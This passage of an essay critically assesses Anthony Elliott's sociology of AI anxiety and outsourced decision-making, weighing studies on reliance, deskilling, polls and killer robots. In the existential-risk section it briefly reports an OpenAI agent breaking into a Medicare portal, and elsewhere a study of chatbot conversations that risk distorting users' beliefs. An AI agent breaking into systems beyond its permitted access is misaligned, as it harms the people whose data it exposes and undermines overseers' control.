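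The best evidence on that question comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, which also had more in-person contact with others. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment ended, but mood and wider well-being did not change significantly. The effect is small, and there are reasons for caution. Participants knew what they had given up, more people dropped out of the one-day group, and anyone unwilling to stop using AI for $40 a week could not take part.

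Even so, this supports Elliott's general claim better than anything in the studies of companion chatbots, although he had looked for the change in romance, therapy and friendship rather than in practical tasks. About 84 percent of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for such tasks, and a fifth had never used AI socially. During the two weeks without ChatGPT, some asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues.

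## Fear, and leaving decisions to machines (2024–2026)

In *Algorithms of Anxiety* (2024), Elliott drew his earlier subjects together in an argument about anxiety. He argued that people may be "as much entranced as inspired" by leaving personal decisions to smart machines. He gave his fullest account of the argument outside his books in his interview with the Blog of the APA that November.

Elliott argues that life is fast and uncertain, which makes people anxious, and that they look for relief in apps, chatbots and virtual assistants, which promise certainty. He calls this "outsourcing" decisions. In his view, it saves people the trouble of thinking about each decision, but it can also "narrow our interests or constrain our desires", and it weakens their ability to run their own lives. They then grow anxious to find the next app that will decide for them, and the cycle starts again.

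Suppose a woman who worries about wasting her holiday asks a chatbot to plan it. The plan is good, so she asks again the next year. The chatbot suggests somewhere similar because it has a record of what she liked, and she never looks at the places she might have found on her own. By the third year she feels uneasy about booking anything without asking it first.

That is believable for some people and some decisions, but Elliott claimed much more. He said that people who use Netflix, Spotify or Uber want to escape the "emotional torments of interpersonal relationships". Most people who order an Uber want to get home, and the ride puts them in a car with a stranger. He also said that people today are "tormented by no greater anxiety" than the need to find apps to decide for them, but anyone waiting for a medical result would be more anxious about that.

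### Algorithmic modernity and Jacques Ellul

Elliott sees the cycle as part of a new period of history, which he calls "algorithmic modernity". Sociologists use "modernity" for the society that grew up with science, industry and bureaucracy, and which already depended on counting and calculation. Elliott thinks the digital revolution has raised these habits "to the second power". A nineteenth-century insurer, for example, calculated how long men of forty lived on average, whereas a health app can estimate the risk for one man, revise it every night and recommend a bedtime.

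He had presented the idea in August 2024 in a plenary lecture at Robophilosophy, a conference on social robots in Aarhus, Denmark. In the abstract, *May AI Be With You*, he described the outsourcing of human agency as a way of containing uncertainty and complexity that "ultimately denies answers". He also claimed that modernity "has come to mean" digital technologies such as smartphones, cloud computing and recommendation systems, a definition that omits other modern developments such as vaccines, sewers and elections. According to Robophilosophy's short report, *Keynote by Anthony Elliott*, he stressed the risks of AI more than the opportunities.

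In the interview, Elliott said his book could be read as an update of Jacques Ellul, the French philosopher and sociologist who wrote *The Technological Society*. Ellul used "technique" to mean machines and any other rational method of making human action more efficient. On Elliott's reading, technique "advances because it advances". People do something because it has become possible, and find a purpose for it later. A company might buy software that scores job applicants' video interviews before anyone has decided what a high score should mean.

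Ellul's view fits poorly with a theory about anxiety. If technology advances whatever people want, their anxieties are not needed to explain it, whereas technology driven by anxious customers has a purpose from the start. Elliott could say that technique explains why companies build these products and anxiety explains why people use them, but he did not make that distinction in the interview.

The British writer Kenan Malik objects to this way of talking. In *Moral outsourcing from humans to machines*, Malik (2023) discussed the case of a man named Reid, whom police arrested after facial recognition software matched him to a suspect. He listed the people who built and deployed the software, those who accepted the match without question, and those who obtained a warrant by claiming that a "credible source" had identified Reid. He argued that blaming the machine hides these people. He took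 the term "moral outsourcing" from the social scientist Rumman Chowdhury.

The objection applies to much of Elliott's language, such as his remark that algorithms "authorize actions". But his theory might help explain what Malik describes. Officers who accept a match without question have handed over a decision, perhaps because doing so relieves them of the burden of making it.

### Evidence on relying on AI

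Experiments partly support the idea that anxious people look for someone else to decide. Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer (2012), in *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern*, found that anxious people were more likely than calm ones to seek advice and rely on it, because anxiety had lowered their confidence. They were also worse at telling good advice from bad. The advisers in these experiments were people, however. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, found that people were less willing to use the best available algorithm when the outcome was harder to predict. Elliott treats uncertainty and anxiety as almost the same thing, but uncertainty about the result can make people less willing to leave decisions to machines.

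Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 2,302 British adults, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. Three-quarters of those who spent twenty minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks afterwards, their well-being was no better than that of people who had only chatted casually with it, so any relief they felt did not last. But the trial did not find lasting harm either, and people who followed the advice may have thought it over and agreed with it.

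There is better evidence that people think less when they rely on AI. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people in office and professional jobs, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. A survey can't show why, and it may be that people trust AI with easy tasks, which need less thought anyway.

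Skills can suffer too. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Before the centres introduced AI that points out suspicious growths, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, the rate in examinations done without the AI was 22.4 percent. The study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so other changes may account for part of the drop. It suggests that relying on AI can weaken a skill even in people who, like these doctors, did not turn to it to calm their nerves.

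Elliott's view that society as a whole is losing its autonomy is harder to support. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for cases where it might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found a severe risk of this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The rate was higher for relationships and lifestyle, the areas that most concern Elliott, and users rated conversations that carried this risk more highly than others. Because so many people use chatbots, a rare problem can still affect a large number of them, but that does not make it a general condition of modern life.

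The last step, from dependence to new anxiety, has the least support. The Americans who gave up AI assistants for two weeks showed no significant change in mood. They should have felt better if dependence were a major source of anxiety, although two weeks is a short break.

Elliott was clearly right that fear of AI is widespread, but polls do not show that relying on AI causes that fear, since people can worry about AI without ever using it. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reported that 64 percent of American adults held that view, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) and found that this was true in all five. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI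 could threaten human survival.

### The "mother of all AI fears"

Elliott listed fifteen fears in the interview, including job losses, deepfakes, cyberattacks, surveillance and the Metaverse. Some appear twice in different words, such as "technological unemployment" and the fear that AI will "make us all redundant". He then added the "mother of all AI fears", that AI will destroy humanity. He called this the existential risk of AI and described it as "the fear of an abrupt end to the world as we know it".

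An existential risk is the chance that something will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, and its size may not match how much people fear it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could gradually lose control of their future as companies and governments replace human workers and decision-makers with AI. This is close to Elliott's argument about outsourcing, but extends it from dating and shopping to the economy and the state. Elliott did not make the connection, and treated existential risk only as the largest item in a list of things that frighten people.

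A sociologist can explain why people fear something without finding out whether they are right. If a man is afraid of flying because his uncle died in a crash, that explains his fear, but someone has to inspect his plane to learn whether it is safe. With AI, the relevant evidence is what the systems can do, whether they follow instructions, and whether people can stop them when they don't, not how many people are frightened. The OpenAI agent that broke into a Medicare portal in June 2026 is a small piece of such evidence.

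Other commentators have made the same leap more openly. Malik (2024), in *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology*, looked for what lies beneath existential fears of AI, and the headline in the Observer accused technology companies of inciting those fears "to evade scrutiny". Some companies may do so, but a motive to spread fear doesn't show that the danger is unreal. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), two Oxford professors, argued in *Expert Comment* that if companies say their own technology could be catastrophic, the people whose support makes it possible should not settle for assurances that the economy will grow. Their argument doesn't settle how large the risk is either, but it gives readers a way to respond to the warnings.

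Elliott's best reply would be that he is asking a different question. Fears have consequences whether or not they are justified, because frightened people vote, choose careers and support laws accordingly. Fear may even change the risk, if public alarm leads governments to make companies more careful. This is reflexivity, the idea he took from Giddens, and it is a good reason to study fear. He could add that a dramatic fear distracts people from ordinary changes. In *Forging Better Futures*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Jones (2026) wondered whether the story of "AI as Overlord" had become a "spell" that stops people noticing the quieter ways AI is already changing them. But the story could distract people and still be true, and Jones also said that such fears deserve to be taken seriously.

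Elliott does not seem to have taken a public position on how to align advanced AI with what people intend, or how to keep it under human control. This fits his long-standing focus on the present rather than the future, and his impatience in 2019 with "euphoric" and "cataclysmic" visions. Having no position was easier to defend in 2019, when his colleagues on the ACOLA report thought human-level software was decades away at the earliest.

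### Killer robots in forty countries

Elliott's most alarming example of outsourcing was war. He said that armies were "literally outsourcing killing to smart machines". He cited Sir Roger Carr, whom he called the "former CEO" of the arms manufacturer BAE, as saying that some forty countries had developed killer robot technology, but warned that precise figures were not available.

Carr was BAE's chairman, not its chief executive. He gave the figure at Davos on 21 January 2016, in the panel discussion listed in the World Economic Forum's *What If* (2016), almost nine years before Elliott used it. The claim had also become stronger by then. According to The Next Web's *40 countries are working on killer robots* (2016), Carr said that forty countries were "working on" the technology, which doesn't mean that they had it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Saving humanity from killer robots starts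 today, say scientists* reported it in much the same way. Neither report explains how Carr counted, or how much independence a weapon needed to qualify.

Elliott also left out Carr's main point. AFP's *Stop killer robots before it is too late, scientists tell Davos forum* (2016) quotes Carr as calling for an "umbilical link, man to machine", so that a person decides when to deploy a weapon and can stop it. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, whose account misdates the panel to 2015, reported that all four speakers wanted a treaty against weapons outside human control. Elliott had published a journal article on drones and "killer bots" in 2019, but in the interview he described the danger without mentioning a treaty or any other limit.

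### Jobs and the We Society podcast

In January 2025 Elliott discussed AI and work on We Society, a podcast from Britain's Academy of Social Sciences hosted by the academy's president, the journalist Will Hutton. The episode summary, *Anxiety, Artificial Intelligence and work with Anthony Elliott*, begins with warehouses that use AI to fulfil orders and the question of whether workers are "on their way out". It then describes power as firmly in the hands of Silicon Valley, with governments and the public "on the side-lines".

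The producers wrote this, so it is not evidence of Elliott's views, but it suggests a simpler explanation of public anxiety than his. People may be anxious about AI because they could lose their jobs to it and have no say in how companies use it. A warehouse worker in that position can explain her worry without a theory of outsourced decisions, and understanding her own feelings will not give her a say in how her employer uses AI.

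Other academics have been more willing to judge whether the fear of unemployment is justified. Judy Wajcman, who had responded to Elliott's 2019 lecture in London, said in LSE's *Will AI free us from work?* that people had asked her the same question during the microelectronic revolution and that "we don't learn from history". Susskind (2025) argued in *Automation Anxiety*, a lecture at Gresham College, that earlier fears of a world with too little work had proved wrong, but that the workers who held them had "legitimate grievances". A weaver who lost his trade gained little from the jobs that others found later. History is a weaker guide if AI, unlike earlier machines, can learn both the old jobs and the new ones. Wajcman and Susskind still gave their audiences reasons to be more or less afraid, whereas Elliott's list gives none.

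### Emotional literacy

Elliott's remedy is "emotional literacy", by which he means a shared understanding of how people engage with smart machines and why they rely on them. He called on governments, big technology companies, users, consumers and citizens to "come together" to create it. He did not say what each should do, who would pay, or how to tell whether it was working. His 2019 proposal for digital literacy was more specific and included short courses with certificates.

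Technology companies are doubtful partners, since many earn more when people rely on their products. Elliott also said that predictions now make it "tremendously difficult" for people to sense what they want in life. If so, understanding the problem may not be enough to solve it, just as smokers who understand addiction often keep smoking. It might help more to change the products. For instance, a video service could stop playing the next episode automatically, or a chatbot could ask what a user thinks before giving advice.

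The Australian community panel that Nickels described had a more usable idea, which was to treat knowing when not to use AI as a skill. A teacher could set a class the same task with and without a chatbot, then ask the pupils which decisions they would rather have made themselves. Elliott's idea could support such a lesson, but he has not yet developed it.

Elliott was more confident about his influence, telling the Blog of the APA that his research had "directly influenced policy on AI" and giving his membership of the ACOLA working group as an example. Membership shows that officials wanted his advice, but not that they took it.

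### The reviews and the 2026 talks

Reviewers disagreed about how gloomy *Algorithms of Anxiety* was. HotTopics, a website for senior executives, called it "far from a dystopian takedown" and praised Elliott for avoiding "doomsday speculation", but said the book offered few frameworks for action. James Smithies of the Australian National University, reviewing it for Thesis Eleven in 2025, found the last chapter, a catalogue of fears, "particularly grim".

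Smithies admired the book's use of Freud to connect algorithms with fear and violence, especially in a chapter on the Netflix series *Squid Game*, and called it "another wake-up call". But he thought that critics of algorithms often mistake one component of digital technology for the whole. An algorithm runs on servers and chips, reaches people through an interface, and belongs to a company with a marketing department. Smithies therefore preferred to speak of a "digital" modernity. The distinction matters in practice because a government can regulate a company or tax a data centre, but can do little about a mood that algorithms have supposedly spread through society.

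He also complained of a "depressing sense of determinism" and asked where the stories of successful resistance and creative use were. He mentioned political activism on social media, sustainable journalism in Africa, and rural Chinese communities that resisted mobile phones. These are fair examples of people keeping control of technology, though the Chinese example shows little about people who already let an app choose for them.

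Elliott has since put his claim more cautiously. On 4 September 2026 he gave a half-hour public talk online at the start of a month's residency at the Paris Institute for Advanced Study. In the talk's abstract, *Transformations of Agency* (Elliott, 2026), he wrote that outsourcing decisions to smart machines "does not necessarily erode agency and undermine autonomy", but can do so. In 2024 he had described people's autonomy as becoming "threateningly frail", although he also allowed that delegation could bring benefits and new opportunities.

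The cautious version is easier to defend and fits the evidence better, but hardly anyone would deny it. To be useful, it needs to specify which decisions, which people and how much reliance it covers. The Paris project makes a start by separating public life from personal life. A person can delete a dating app but cannot opt out when a government department uses software to assess her benefits.

His next project, at the University of Grenoble in October and November 2026, returned to loneliness. The university's fellowship page describes a "loneliness paradox", in which people are more isolated even as they appear more connected than ever, and a plan to compare how different cultures use companion chatbots. The comparison could supply the specifics missing from his earlier claim that the digital revolution is uneven across the globe. He was also due to take up a visiting fellowship at St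 Cross College, Oxford, in 2026, according to Adelaide University.
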